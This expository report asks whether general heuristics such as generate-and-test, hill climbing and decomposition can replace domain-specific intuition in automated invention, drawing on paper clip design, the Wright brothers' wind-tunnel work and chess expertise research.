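# Can general problem-solving heuristics replace domain-specific intuition in automated invention?

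## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Automated invention is the attempt to have a computer program design a new device or method that meets a need. Researchers have worked on it, and on the related problem of automated scientific discovery, since the 1950s. Much of the early work relied on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest, rank or rule out steps in a search without guaranteeing that it succeeds. Some heuristics apply almost anywhere ("break the problem into parts"), while others make sense only in one field. Human inventors use both kinds, and experienced ones also have an intuition for what is worth trying in their field, which they often cannot explain. The dispute is over whether a program with a good stock of general heuristics could do without that intuition and the knowledge of the field behind it.

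### A problem about wire

Around the end of the nineteenth century, once steel wire and jigs for bending it were available, inventors tried to make a wire clip for loose papers. A good clip had to slide on easily and grip tightly without tearing the paper. Bradshaw (2005), in *Invention and Artificial Intelligence*, looks at several American patents from the period and finds that the clips differ a good deal in shape, but all are nearly flat and have wire that loops over itself to pinch the sheets.

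One general rule an inventor might apply to this problem is "combine two existing devices". The psychologists Robert Weber and David Perkins call it the join heuristic, and in their example an awl joined to a scraper makes a pointed knife. For loose papers, one could join a pin, which is small and cheap, to a clamp, which grips without making holes. This gives the inventor a useful hint, to look for something the size of a pin that holds like a clamp. But it leaves open how to bend the wire, which is most of the problem. Weber and Perkins also restrict the rule to objects with related functions, which excludes pairs such as a can opener and a computer monitor. The restriction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which functions are related.

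A rule specific to clip design would be "keep the wire in one plane and bring it back over itself". It immediately rules out most bad clip designs but doesn't help someone design a telephone.

### The terms

Suppose a clip is a piece of wire with six bends. At each bend, the wire can turn by one of three angles in any of eight directions around its own axis. That gives 24 choices per bend and 24⁶, or about 191 million, ways to bend the wire. These make up the *search space*, the set of all candidates that given building blocks and operations can produce. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* entry, each arrangement is a state, and operators (here, adding or changing a bend) turn one state into another until the search reaches a goal state.

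The flatness rule excludes most candidates. The first bend can go in any direction, because it fixes the plane. Each of the other five must stay in that plane, which leaves two of the eight directions. So one candidate in 4⁵, or 1,024, is flat. If all workable clips are flat, the rule raises the *hit rate*, the share of generated candidates that turn out to be useful, about a thousandfold before anyone bends any wire.

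Besides low hit rates, the layout of the search space can make invention difficult. *Creative Heuristics* (Deckert, 2017) describes Perkins's distinction between "homing spaces", where a gradient leads towards the target, and "Klondike spaces", named after the gold fields, where payoffs are rare and lie in isolated patches. In a Klondike space, a searcher finds it hard to leave a half-good patch and, over long stretches, has no clue which direction is better.

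A lot also depends on the *representation*, the language in which candidates are written, because it determines which of them are short and easy to reach. If a programmer describes clips as a series of left and right turns on a flat sheet, every candidate will be flat. The program then benefits from an assumption about flatness that none of its rules states, so it is hard to judge how much knowledge a program contains by counting its rules. People also benefit from a good representation. In the encyclopedia chapter *Invention*, Welling counts Mendeleev's arrangement of the elements in a two-dimensional grid as a crucial step towards seeing the pattern in them.

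In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) first defines a heuristic as knowledge that suggests plausible actions or warns against implausible ones, then finds this definition too loose. To guide a search rather than explain a success afterwards, a heuristic needs an if-part specifying when its action is appropriate. His example of a very general heuristic is that if an operation takes two things of the same kind, it is worth looking at what happens when both are the same thing. In symbols, given f(x, y), define g(x) = f(x, x). Multiplication then yields squaring, addition yields doubling, and subtraction always yields zero. Outside mathematics, the same rule leads to the idea of a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) that compiles itself.

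A *weak method* is a heuristic procedure that needs almost no knowledge of the field. The standard account comes from Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, who contrast weak methods with strong ones, tailored to the structure of a particular field. Three weak methods will come up repeatedly:

- Generate-and-test produces candidates and checks each one. For clips, bend wires in any way at all and try each on a stack of paper.
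- Hill climbing makes a small change and keeps it if the result is better. Alter one bend, and keep the new shape if it grips more tightly.
- Means-ends analysis compares the candidate with the goal, picks out a difference and applies an operation that reduces it. The clip tears the paper, so turn the sharp end away from the sheet.

The third method works only if the program can associate torn paper with sharp ends. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this. In their view, weak methods use whatever knowledge is available, and with very little they are about as inefficient as random search.

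"Turn the sharp end away from the sheet" is a *domain-specific heuristic* because it mentions the objects of one field and is useful only there. *Domain-specific intuition* is harder to define, but here it means fast judgement about what is promising in a field, learned from experience in it and often not put into words. A wire-worker who handles a sample and feels at once that it will lose its grip is using this kind of intuition. Welling describes three kinds of intuition: a feeling that a solution is on track, a feeling of where to look next, and an answer that arrives as an image, as in Kekulé's dream of a snake and the ring structure of benzene. He thinks unconscious pattern recognition is the most likely explanation, but grants that no clear theory exists. The line between intuition and heuristics may also be blurry because, according to Lenat, experts asked for their rules of thumb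 usually deny having any or give only a small fraction of them.

Finally, an inventing program has a *proposer*, which generates candidates, and an *evaluator*, which tests them. In the clip case, the proposer might be a routine that lists sequences of bends, and the evaluator a clerk with ten sheets of paper. Either can contain knowledge of the field. A program whose proposer has no such knowledge may still do well if its evaluator is fast and accurate. Such evaluators are much easier to build in some fields than in others. In 1982 Lenat thought mathematics, programming and games were the most suitable fields, because everything in them can happen inside the machine. Krenn and Champion (2026) propose evaluating less tangible qualities by turning scientific aims such as surprise and interest into objectives that a program can compute.

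### Invention and discovery

An invention is a device or method that meets a need, while a discovery is the finding of a fact or a law. Under the European Patent Office's *Guidelines for Examination*, nobody can patent the finding that a known material withstands mechanical shock, but a railway sleeper made from the material could well be patentable. Welling describes this as the difference between "what" knowledge and "how" knowledge.

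Many of the programs that bear on automated invention found or rediscovered concepts in mathematics and laws in physics and chemistry, which is not invention in this sense. They still count as evidence because discovery and invention can both take the form of a heuristic search through a large space. Simon goes further in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, arguing that discovery is simply problem solving and needs no theory of its own. The two activities also mix in practice. Bradshaw points out that the inventors of the airplane had to make scientific discoveries along the way.

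Evidence from scientific discovery programs applies only partly to invention. An invention faces a fairly simple test, whether it works, but the goal in much of science is vague, as Simon and colleagues concede. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that scientific problems are often ill defined, so someone has to define the search space and the goal before a heuristic search can begin, and that the early programs could not decide for themselves which data were relevant. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) places most of this classic work under the "easy problem" of science, which is solving a problem that people have already specified. We can therefore learn something about search from a successful discovery program, but rather little about how to find a problem worth solving.

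### The argument against general heuristics

The case for thinking that general heuristics fall short has four premises:

1. Inventors use many heuristics.
2. Their success depends on selecting, adapting and combining those heuristics to fit the situation.
3. That selection draws on knowledge of the field.
4. Abstract heuristics do not contain that knowledge.

The conclusion is that abstract heuristics alone cannot replace the inventor's intuition.

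Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. A teaching handout from the University of Michigan (2018) presents 77 design heuristics, each of which researchers observed several times across different designers and problems. Welling lists eleven strategies, from splitting a problem into subgoals to deliberate play. Deckert reports that Perkins and Weber found inventors mostly work somewhere between sheer chance and a safe bet, which is roughly what one would expect of people using rules of thumb.

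The evidence for premise 2 is less direct. The University of Michigan handout advises designers to combine several heuristics for one idea, or to apply a heuristic to an idea they already have. This makes it plausible that combining heuristics matters, but it doesn't establish that *choosing* them well matters, since a designer could draw heuristics at random and keep whatever works. Welling admits that it is often hard to tell which heuristics contributed to a particular invention, and that little is known about the criteria by which inventors sift their ideas. Lenat's point about if-parts gives some theoretical support, because a heuristic applied in the wrong situation wastes effort. How much it wastes depends on how much work it takes to test a bad candidate.

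*How do designers generate new ideas* is relevant to premise 3. It compared engineers with industrial designers and found that they used very similar heuristics, though industrial designers put more emphasis on the user's experience, the product's surroundings and added features. The similarity suggests that the heuristics are general, and the difference in emphasis suggests that training in a field influences which ones people choose. That difference might also come from what the two professions are trying to achieve rather than from what they know. Welling makes the stronger claim that people can create novelty with limited knowledge but that the result will be poor. That seems right for nanotechnology but is less obvious for paper clips.

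Premise 4 is close to true by definition, since a method counts as general only if it depends on little knowledge of any particular field. But abstract heuristics that lack this knowledge at the start might acquire it through use, just as a surveyor in Peru can map the country by following a manual that contains no map of it. The conclusion therefore requires a further premise, usually unstated, that heuristics cannot acquire the knowledge this way, or cannot do so well enough. The argument must also define "alone", because if a program applies a general procedure to a million records of past inventions, it's unclear whether the procedure or the records have replaced the inventor's intuition.

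### Three readings of "replace"

On the *strong reading*, general heuristics are enough for invention without knowledge of the field. This contradicts the argument's conclusion. The best case for this reading comes from Simon and colleagues, who observe that in entirely new territory strong methods "are simply not available, by definition". Where nobody has the relevant knowledge yet, experts lose much of their advantage and have to search by trial and error, as novices do. Laird and Newell (1983), in *A Universal Weak Method*, suggest that weak methods may form the basis of all intelligent systems, although in their scheme the way a system searches still depends on what it knows about the task.

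It would support the strong reading if a program containing only weak methods produced working inventions in several fields without anyone adjusting it in between. It would count against the reading if hit rates collapsed whenever someone removed the field's own rules, or if successful programs turned out to contain knowledge of the field in their representation or evaluator. Success in a very small space would settle little either way, because a computer that can test all 191 million clips doesn't need heuristics.

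The *middle reading* is that general heuristics, applied to experience, can produce the domain-specific heuristics a field needs. On this reading, the domain knowledge is necessary, but a person doesn't have to supply it. Lenat describes three ways new heuristics arise: specialising a general rule, generalising a narrow one, and drawing an analogy to a rule that worked elsewhere. For example, if a program repeatedly joined sharp tools to paper-holders and got torn paper, it might specialise the join heuristic by adding an exception for sharp tools. Lenat attributed the eventual failure of his mathematics program AM to its inability to find new domain-specific heuristics, and he took up that problem in *EURISKO*.

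A program would support the middle reading if it began without a field's rules, wrote some, and then had a higher hit rate on problems it had not met before. The record would also need to show that the program picked out the good rules itself, because a human who discards the bad ones without reporting it is supplying the judgement in dispute. The reading would lose support if the program soon stopped producing new rules, or if its rules merely restated what the programmer had put in.

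The *weak reading* (the label has nothing to do with weak methods) is that one general procedure is enough for any field once the system has learned that field's knowledge from data. Someone can hold this and accept the four-premise argument in full, because the heuristics still rely on the inventor's knowledge, though nobody had to write it down as rules. A single learning procedure that did well in unrelated fields when only the data changed would support the weak reading. A need for new hand-built parts in every field, or persistent failure where past examples are scarce, would count against it. The most informative trials would use a field that is missing from the data. If a system did well there, its general method would deserve more of the credit, and the result would start to support the strong reading.

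## How do human inventors choose and combine heuristics?

The argument against general heuristics depends on the claims that inventors succeed by choosing and combining the right heuristics, and that knowledge of the field guides their choice. Researchers have mostly looked for evidence in the history of inventions. They treat an invention as the end of a search and ask which heuristics could have led to it, and sometimes why other people searching the same space found nothing.

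### Joining related objects

Weber and Perkins's join heuristic can produce complicated objects if an inventor applies it repeatedly. Bradshaw starts from their pointed knife and adds a screwdriver, scissors, a corkscrew and a saw to get the Swiss army knife. Joining only functionally related objects keeps the number of combinations manageable. Without that restriction, a program with 1,000 objects on file would have 499,500 pairs to consider, most of them pointless.

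The rule that two functions should be related is general, but how well it works depends on knowledge about objects and the people who use them. A corkscrew and a saw do different things, but they are related because someone on a camping trip may want both. A clock and a radio have even less in common, yet a clock radio is useful to anyone who likes to wake up to the news. A strict version of the rule would miss the clock radio, while a loose version would let most of the 499,500 pairs back in.

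The same goes for other rules of Weber's that Deckert lists, such as joining an invention to its inverse. An example would be a pencil with an eraser on the end, which an inventor could find only by knowing that erasers undo what pencils do. Deckert also points out that studies of this kind look for rules that could have led to the invention and might help future inventors, rather than trying to recover what inventors were actually thinking. The knife therefore shows that the join heuristic can describe a good invention, which is only weak evidence that anyone used it. Surviving tools are also a biased sample. Nobody keeps a record of useless joins, so we can't work out how often the rule succeeds.

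### Airplanes before the Wright brothers

A better test would include failed attempts, which are common in the history of the airplane. In *The Invention of the Airplane*, Bradshaw and Lienert (1991) collected flight distances for 85 gliders and powered craft, the vast majority of the well-documented attempts. They date the period of invention from 1799, when Sir George Cayley first described a fixed-wing aircraft, to 1909, when several practical airplanes flew at an air show in Reims.

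In his later paper, Bradshaw describes four heuristics that he and Lienert found in the historical records:

- *Analogy to nature.* Inventors modelled their craft on songbirds, bats and even beetles.
- *Copycat.* An inventor adopted someone else's design. The Wrights themselves took over a sturdy biplane layout from the engineer Octave Chanute and his colleague Augustus Herring.
- *More is better.* Phillips, an English inventor, built a craft with at least 196 airfoils in four racks, without realising that turbulence from the front ones would spoil the airflow over those behind.
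- *Make small changes.* Archdeacon started with a crude copy of a Wright craft and shortened its lower wing. He then replaced first the rear wing and finally both wings with ellipses, a shape with particularly bad aerodynamics.

Analogy and copycat supply a whole design, and the other two heuristics revise it. None of the four includes any knowledge of aerodynamics, and an inventor could use them just as well to invent a boat.

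Bradshaw and Lienert multiplied the options for nine aircraft features, including the number of wings, their curvature and the position of the tail, and got 12,960,000 possible designs. Bradshaw later spoke of billions, using a longer list with up to 196 wings, three choices for lateral control and up to eight propellers. Extending the original multiplication this way gives about 860 million, so "billions" requires finer steps for measurements such as wingspan. The exact figure doesn't matter much, because all of these totals far exceed the somewhat more than a hundred designs that inventors built and tested in 110 years, and airworthy designs were rare.

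Inventors other than the Wrights made almost no progress. Bradshaw fitted a trend line to the best flights of these inventors' craft up to December 1905 and found a slightly negative slope, so later machines did, if anything, a little worse than earlier ones. Only four of the 39 non-Wright craft tested up to 1906 flew more than 300 feet, while the Wrights were making flights of 24 miles by 1905.

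Bradshaw and Lienert left out craft that never flew, so the trend line would not show any fall in the share of complete failures over the century. Distance is also a crude measure for gliders, since a good hill and a steady wind help. But correcting for these problems could hardly close a gap of more than 400 to 1.

### Why test flights taught inventors so little

Most of these inventors used hill climbing. They built a complete craft, tested it, changed something and tried again. This works if an inventor can tell which changes are improvements, but a test flight rarely shows this. A craft may come down early because the wings give too little lift, the frame causes too much drag, the centre of lift is in the wrong place, or the pilot made a mistake. Updrafts and air temperature also affect the result.

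Suppose an inventor fits a new wing that adds 20 feet to the flight and a new tail that subtracts 30, on a day when a gust adds 5. The flight is 5 feet shorter than the previous one, and the inventor may well throw away the better wing. The test is even less informative if a fault keeps the craft on the ground, because then a good wing and a bad wing both score zero. Bradshaw and Lienert report that inventors quite often replaced a moderately successful craft with one that couldn't fly.

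Testing whole craft was of some use. In 1896 Chanute built a glider with six pairs of wings that he could move around. With all six at the front it was top-heavy, so he tried other arrangements, and eventually the glider flew 82 feet with five pairs in front and one behind. After he added another surface above the wings, it flew 188 feet. This was real progress by hill climbing, but Chanute had designed the glider to be easy to rearrange, and even so he could try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

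### How the Wrights divided the problem

The Wrights separated the functions an airplane has to perform and worked on them one at a time, which Bradshaw calls *functional decomposition*. They began with control. Wilbur realised that twisting the wings in opposite directions could stop a craft from rolling, and in 1899 the brothers successfully tested the idea on a kite with a five-foot wingspan. When they built a full-size glider the next year, they were confident about control and wanted to measure lift, so they mostly flew it as an unmanned kite with the twisting mechanism tied off.

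The Wrights also set each part a numerical target. For instance, if the pilot weighs 80 kilos and the glider 45, the wings must lift 125 kilos. With a target like this, they could stop at any wing that met it, and they could tell when a design had failed. The 1901 glider performed nearly as well as anything that had flown before, and an inventor who was hill climbing would probably have been delighted. The Wrights were discouraged because it produced much less lift than they had calculated.

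Finding the problem by flying gliders for another season would have been slow, so in the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built wind tunnels and instruments and tested model wings. Bradshaw and Lienert count fifty wing designs in three weeks, and Bradshaw later estimated between 80 and 200 for the whole series. The brothers learned that long, thin wings do better than short, broad ones, and that the highest point of the wing's curve should be near the front edge. They used these results to build a glider in 1902, which flew very well. They then used the tunnel to find a good shape for a propeller.

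Judging each subsystem separately greatly reduces the number of tests an inventor needs. An aircraft with four subsystems and 100 options for each has 100⁴, or 100 million, possible designs. If the inventor can judge each subsystem separately, there are only 400 options to test, which would take about six months at a rate of fifty tests in three weeks. Rejecting one wing also eliminates the million designs that contain it.

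These figures overstate the advantage because an inventor doesn't need the best design. Suppose one option in ten is good enough in each subsystem. Then one whole design in 10,000 works, and an inventor picking designs at random would need about 10,000 attempts on average, compared with about 40 if the parts are tested separately. Decomposition then reduces the number of tests by a factor of 250, rather than the 250,000 in the first calculation.

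A more serious problem is that subsystems interact. A bigger engine weighs more, so the wings must lift more. If the inventor had to test wings and engines in pairs, the number of tests would rise from 400 to 10,200. The Wrights avoided this by using an equation to calculate how much lift and thrust the craft needed, so that they could test a wing without an engine.

### Finding the missing lift

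NASA gives the lift equation that the Wrights used as

L = k × V² × A × c

where L is the lift in pounds, V is the wind speed in miles per hour and A is the wing area in square feet. The number k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, is the force on a flat plate of one square foot facing a wind of one mile per hour. The lift coefficient c gives a wing's lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area, and it depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Wrights took k = 0.005, the usual value, and based c on the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had made many glider flights before a crash killed him in 1896.

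They designed the 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds (100 for itself and 150 for a pilot) in a 15 mph wind, at an angle of 5 degrees. Since 15² is 225, this means

250 = 0.005 × 225 × (A × c), so A × c ≈ 222.

In practice the glider could barely lift its own 100 pounds in such a wind, even at a much steeper angle. At least one of the numbers had to be wrong. The modern value of k is about 0.0033, and putting that into the equation gives

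0.0033 × 225 × 222 ≈ 165 pounds.

So the error in k accounts for the drop from 250 pounds to 165. The further drop from 165 to 100 or less must come mostly from c, which for this wing can't have been more than about 60% of the value the brothers assumed.

Historians' accounts differ on which number was wrong. Bradshaw writes that the wind tunnel showed the accepted coefficient of lift to be incorrect. Jakob says in *Visions of a Flying Machine* that an error in Smeaton's coefficient, k, would have explained the poor lift. According to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, an account of the tunnel experiments, the brothers found by mid-December 1901 that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct and that k was far off. NASA's explanation, which fits the calculation best, is that k was wrong and that the Wrights had applied Lilienthal's coefficients, which were right for his short, elliptical wings, to long,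 rectangular ones.

The brothers found one error by experiment and the other by rechecking their calculations. In a letter of 6 October 1901, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur describes mounting a small curved surface and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel so that the wind pushed them in opposite directions. Lilienthal's table implied that they would balance with the curved surface at 5 degrees, but it took 18. Wilbur then rechecked the glider calculations and traced an error to k, noting that the American scientist Samuel Langley and others had measured values about a third lower. The brothers had not yet built the instrument they used for their main series of tests. Jakob says that k had gone unquestioned for almost 150 years, which seems too strong, because NASA reports published values ranging from 0.0027 to 0.005. A better value was already in print, and the unexpected result of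 the bicycle test gave Wilbur a reason to look for it.

Wilbur was less successful with the other coefficient. In the same letter he was "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was seriously wrong, even though Chanute (1900), in *Octave Chanute to Wilber Wright*, had told him ten months earlier that tests with models agreed closely with it. Wilbur probably had as much feel for gliders as anyone alive by then, but he needed wind tunnel measurements to learn that Chanute was more nearly right.

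The equation also explains why such small experiments were enough. The Wrights' balance compared the lift of a model wing with the force on a flat plate of equal area in the same airstream. Dividing the lift by that force cancels k, V² and A, which leaves c. The brothers could therefore measure c with a model a few inches long, without knowing the true value of k. They could then use c and k to calculate the lift of a full-size wing. Suppose a model gives c = 0.5 and the craft must lift 250 pounds at 20 mph. With k = 0.0033, it needs about 380 square feet of wing. The old k gives 250 square feet, which would be too small to lift the craft at that speed. Bradshaw describes this as using theory in place of search, since without the equation the Wrights might have needed a tunnel large enough for full-size wings, which they almost certainly couldn't have afforded.

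### Was it the method or the knowledge?

One can read this story as a success for general heuristics. "Split the problem into parts and test them separately" applies to almost anything, and it seems to be what the Wrights had and their rivals lacked. Bradshaw and Lienert consider other explanations. The Wrights worked as a team, but so did the Voisin brothers and the Lilienthals. They had little money, but so did most inventors. They were good at building light, strong structures and they mastered gliders before adding an engine, as did Lilienthal, Chanute and Herring. Their interest in actively controlling the craft was unusual, but they had largely solved that problem by 1899 and still had to solve lift and propulsion.

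This elimination is useful but not conclusive. Bradshaw and Lienert acknowledge that each factor might be common while the combination is rare. They also say that nobody knows how the Wrights came to work this way. Because only one team in the comparison succeeded, almost anything peculiar to the Wrights could look like the cause.

One can also explain the Wrights' success by their knowledge of flight. The instruction to split a problem doesn't specify where to split it. Dividing an airplane into left and right halves would follow the instruction but wouldn't help. The Wrights divided the problem into lift, thrust and control, and they inherited part of this division from Cayley. Bradshaw's *The Tale of the Airplane* describes how Cayley worked out from long study of birds that their wings provide both lift and thrust. He saw that separate systems could do the two jobs, which an inventor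 who simply copied a bird would have missed.

Concentrating on one part isn't enough either. Sir Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, focused on power and spent £20,000 on a four-ton steam-driven craft. In 1894 it rose two feet, broke a guard rail and never ran again. Chanute watched the Wrights' gliders succeed and still didn't appreciate how much active control mattered. Both men were capable engineers who misjudged which functions needed work.

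The brothers also needed knowledge at the later steps: mechanics to set targets for each part, the lift equation to interpret their measurements, and other people's data to find the error in k. *Flying bicycles* (2005), a study of the Wrights' reasoning, emphasises how they used knowledge to diagnose faults and how they used analogy. For example, they treated a propeller as a wing that moves in a circle, so they could apply what they had learned about wings. According to the study, the psychological theories of the time could not explain either skill, and the programs based on those theories could not reproduce them.

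On balance, the Wrights' case counts against the claim that general heuristics can fully replace domain-specific intuition. A program given only the rule "decompose" could not determine what to separate or what to measure. But the case also gives little support to the view that the Wrights succeeded because of intuition built up through experience. Chanute and Lilienthal had at least as much experience as the Wrights had at the start. Wilbur himself told his brother after the 1901 trials that man would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew just over two years later.

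The middle reading fits better. Bradshaw and Lienert stress that the Wright brothers had little theory to guide their choice of wing shape, so within that smaller space they mostly used generate-and-test. The tests gave them domain-specific heuristics they did not have when they began, such as "make the wings long and thin". They got these heuristics by applying a general procedure to measurements, although they started with a good deal of borrowed knowledge.

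How well a heuristic worked also depended on what inventors knew at the time. The French inventor Esnault-Pelterie built what he thought was a perfect copy of the Wright glider, and its failure convinced Europeans that the Wrights were bluffing. After the details of the Wrights' craft became public in 1906, copying worked well because inventors could see which features mattered, and several caught up within three years.

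### What inventors report

The airplane is a single case, and Bradshaw and Lienert accept that not every invention divides up so neatly. *A Two-Path Process Model of Invention* (Mieg, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reviews interviews and surveys that cover many more inventors, though in less detail. The three most common heuristics in Weber's studies are trial and error, analogy with other fields, and splitting a problem into sub-problems. The Wrights used all three. However, Mieg and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a set of heuristics sufficient for invention, despite several attempts.

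Surveys suggest that knowledge matters as well. One questionnaire went to the inventors of 27,531 European patents, and about a third replied. Of the respondents, 77% had a postgraduate education and 26% had a doctorate. Another study found that better-educated inventors hold more patents. These findings are consistent with invention requiring technical knowledge, but education also helps people get jobs in laboratories where companies pay for patents, so the correlation may reflect access to those jobs more than how inventors think.

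Inventors routinely borrow from other fields, whereas psychologists who study expertise generally find that it doesn't transfer even to neighbouring ones. The Montgolfier brothers drew on their family's paper-making business when they invented the hot-air balloon. Mieg and colleagues attribute this borrowing to heuristics, which would make general rules useful where an inventor lacks specialist knowledge. But the Montgolfiers were applying detailed knowledge of paper, so the example doesn't separate the role of heuristics from that of specialist knowledge very well.

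Inventors who describe their work in hindsight may make the process sound more orderly than it was. Observing people at work avoids this problem. *How do designers generate new ideas* observed 12 mechanical engineers and 12 industrial designers, but they were developing early concepts, which is quite different from working on a flying machine for a decade.

In an experiment described in Mieg and colleagues' review, Wolf and Mieg gave inventors complex problems and found no significant link between success and divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. Deliberate control over when to widen the search and when to narrow it best explained the differences in performance, and this measure identified the top 10%. If the result holds up, part of the skill of choosing heuristics may be general, contrary to the third premise of the argument. But everyone in the experiment was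 already an inventor, so it can't show how much such control would help someone without technical knowledge.

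## Can an expert's intuition be written down as general rules?

An experienced engineer may reject a design at a glance and be unable to explain why. If this judgement consists of a few general rules applied quickly, a programmer who discovered the rules could give them to a machine. If it consists of thousands of memories of particular cases, a short list of rules would miss most of it. Psychologists have studied this question mainly through chess, where ratings measure skill precisely and similar positions come up often.

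### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon thought intuition was a matter of memory, and Kahneman and Klein endorse his definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). In that definition, something in the situation serves as a cue, the cue brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. Intuition is therefore "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A chess master who sees a good move is doing much the same thing as a child who sees that an animal is a dog.

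*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) starts from a puzzling result of the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. He found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered, how far ahead they looked or which search heuristics they used. The masters thought of better moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones. General search heuristics can't explain much of the difference in skill if both groups use the same ones.

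De Groot also found that masters could reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a good amateur (a "Class A" player) and a beginner. Some of the positions came from games between strong players, and others had the same pieces on random squares. The table gives the average number of pieces each player put on the right square at the first attempt. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) gives the figures for the random positions, which are estimates read off a graph.

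| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24–26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame, 12–15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random middle game | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The chess master lost his advantage when the pieces were placed at random, so he can't simply have had a better memory. Chase and Simon argue that he saw real positions as a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, someone who remembers 20 pieces must be storing about four in each. In a further test with nine positions from a puzzle book, the master recognised four but recalled them hardly better than the others (83% of pieces against 79%), so he wasn't just remembering whole games.

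Three players is a tiny sample, and the result on random boards turned out to be slightly wrong. In another article, Chase and Simon (1973) reported that everyone from master to novice recalled only three or four pieces on such boards, and psychology textbooks repeated the claim that experts lose their whole advantage. Gobet and Simon later collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's own. If skill made no difference, the probability of 12 or more such results would be about 0.0017. The effect is small, though, since an extra 400 rating points goes with recalling about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one.

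This correction fits the recognition theory well. A player who knows many chunks will recognize a few by chance even on a random board. Gobet and Simon got the same effect from a program that had learned chunks by studying real games.

Chase and Simon estimated that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 of these patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire. The patterns are also very specific. In later experiments, players recalled positions less well when researchers mirrored the board, which suggests that a pattern includes particular squares as well as particular pieces. A principle such as "control the centre" applies equally well to a mirrored board, so masters must know a good deal besides such principles.

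Remembering a chess position is different from choosing a move, and playing well probably takes more than recognition. Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* (1992) points out that chess players at the limit of their ability also do a lot of deliberate planning. Klein and his colleagues found a similar mixture among fire commanders, who used recognition to come up with an option and mental simulation to evaluate it. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, then changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem.

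### Do inventors get enough practice?

Remembered patterns are useful only if they are good guides to new cases. Kahneman documented errors of judgement and Klein studied successful experts, but they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues and enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

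Nurses and fire commanders can meet these conditions, but stock pickers generally can't, because share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them. Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true. He was presumably as confident as a good diagnostician, and confidence is generally a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

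Inventors often meet the first condition, a regular environment, but not the second, enough practice. Steel wire and moving air behave in regular ways that an inventor could learn. But an inventor who works on one device for ten years gets few results to learn from, and nobody has practised on a device that doesn't exist yet. Kahneman and Klein give a rather similar example of missing practice, firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged.

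Expertise also tends to be patchy. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. I expect the same is true of inventors, but this report includes no study that measures it.

A wire-worker who has bent ten thousand pieces of wire can probably tell whether a bend will hold, but has no comparable experience predicting whether office workers will prefer a paper clip to a pin. Inventors can get some of this missing practice by dividing a device into parts they can test quickly, as the Wright brothers did with their wings.

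This weakens the argument against general heuristics in one respect, because the expert's intuition about the newest part of an invention may not be reliable enough to be worth replacing. Kahneman and Klein would partly disagree, because they think creative intuitions also come from patterns in memory. Their example is a word puzzle that asks for one word associated with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone accepts it when they hear it. However, everyone who attempts the puzzle already has the three associations in memory, while an invention may depend on a connection nobody has made before.

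### Knowledge that experts cannot state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can tell, and he called the part they can't put into words tacit knowledge. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A physicist can write down how sharply a rider must turn to correct a given tilt at a given speed, but people don't learn to ride from the formula, and most cyclists have never heard of it.

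Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence research from the 1960s onwards, thought that beginners in any field follow explicit rules, whereas experts respond to the situation as a whole. If he is right, experts who state their rules for an interviewer are describing how a beginner works, and a program built from those rules will perform like a beginner. Dreyfus also argued that applying a rule requires a sense of what is relevant, and that any rules added to supply this sense would themselves require it.

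An essay on Meaningness, the website of a former AI researcher, illustrates the problem of relevance. Someone looking for the cause of manic depression has to ignore infinitely many logical possibilities, such as a particular grain of sand or the density of the letter "t" in Austrian government documents. People's background understanding keeps such ideas from coming up at all, so they don't have to reject them one by one. It is hard to see how anyone could write all of that understanding down.

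Patient questioning can reveal some knowledge that experts can't state at first. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect a dangerous infection before the baby's blood test came back positive, but couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature. They checked the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff. But these were rules about babies, and a few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a general principle would probably not have produced those cues.

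A machine may also be able to learn what experts never put into words. In a 1970 study by Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, 29 clinicians classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict the clinician's own answers. On new cases, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, while people are inconsistent.

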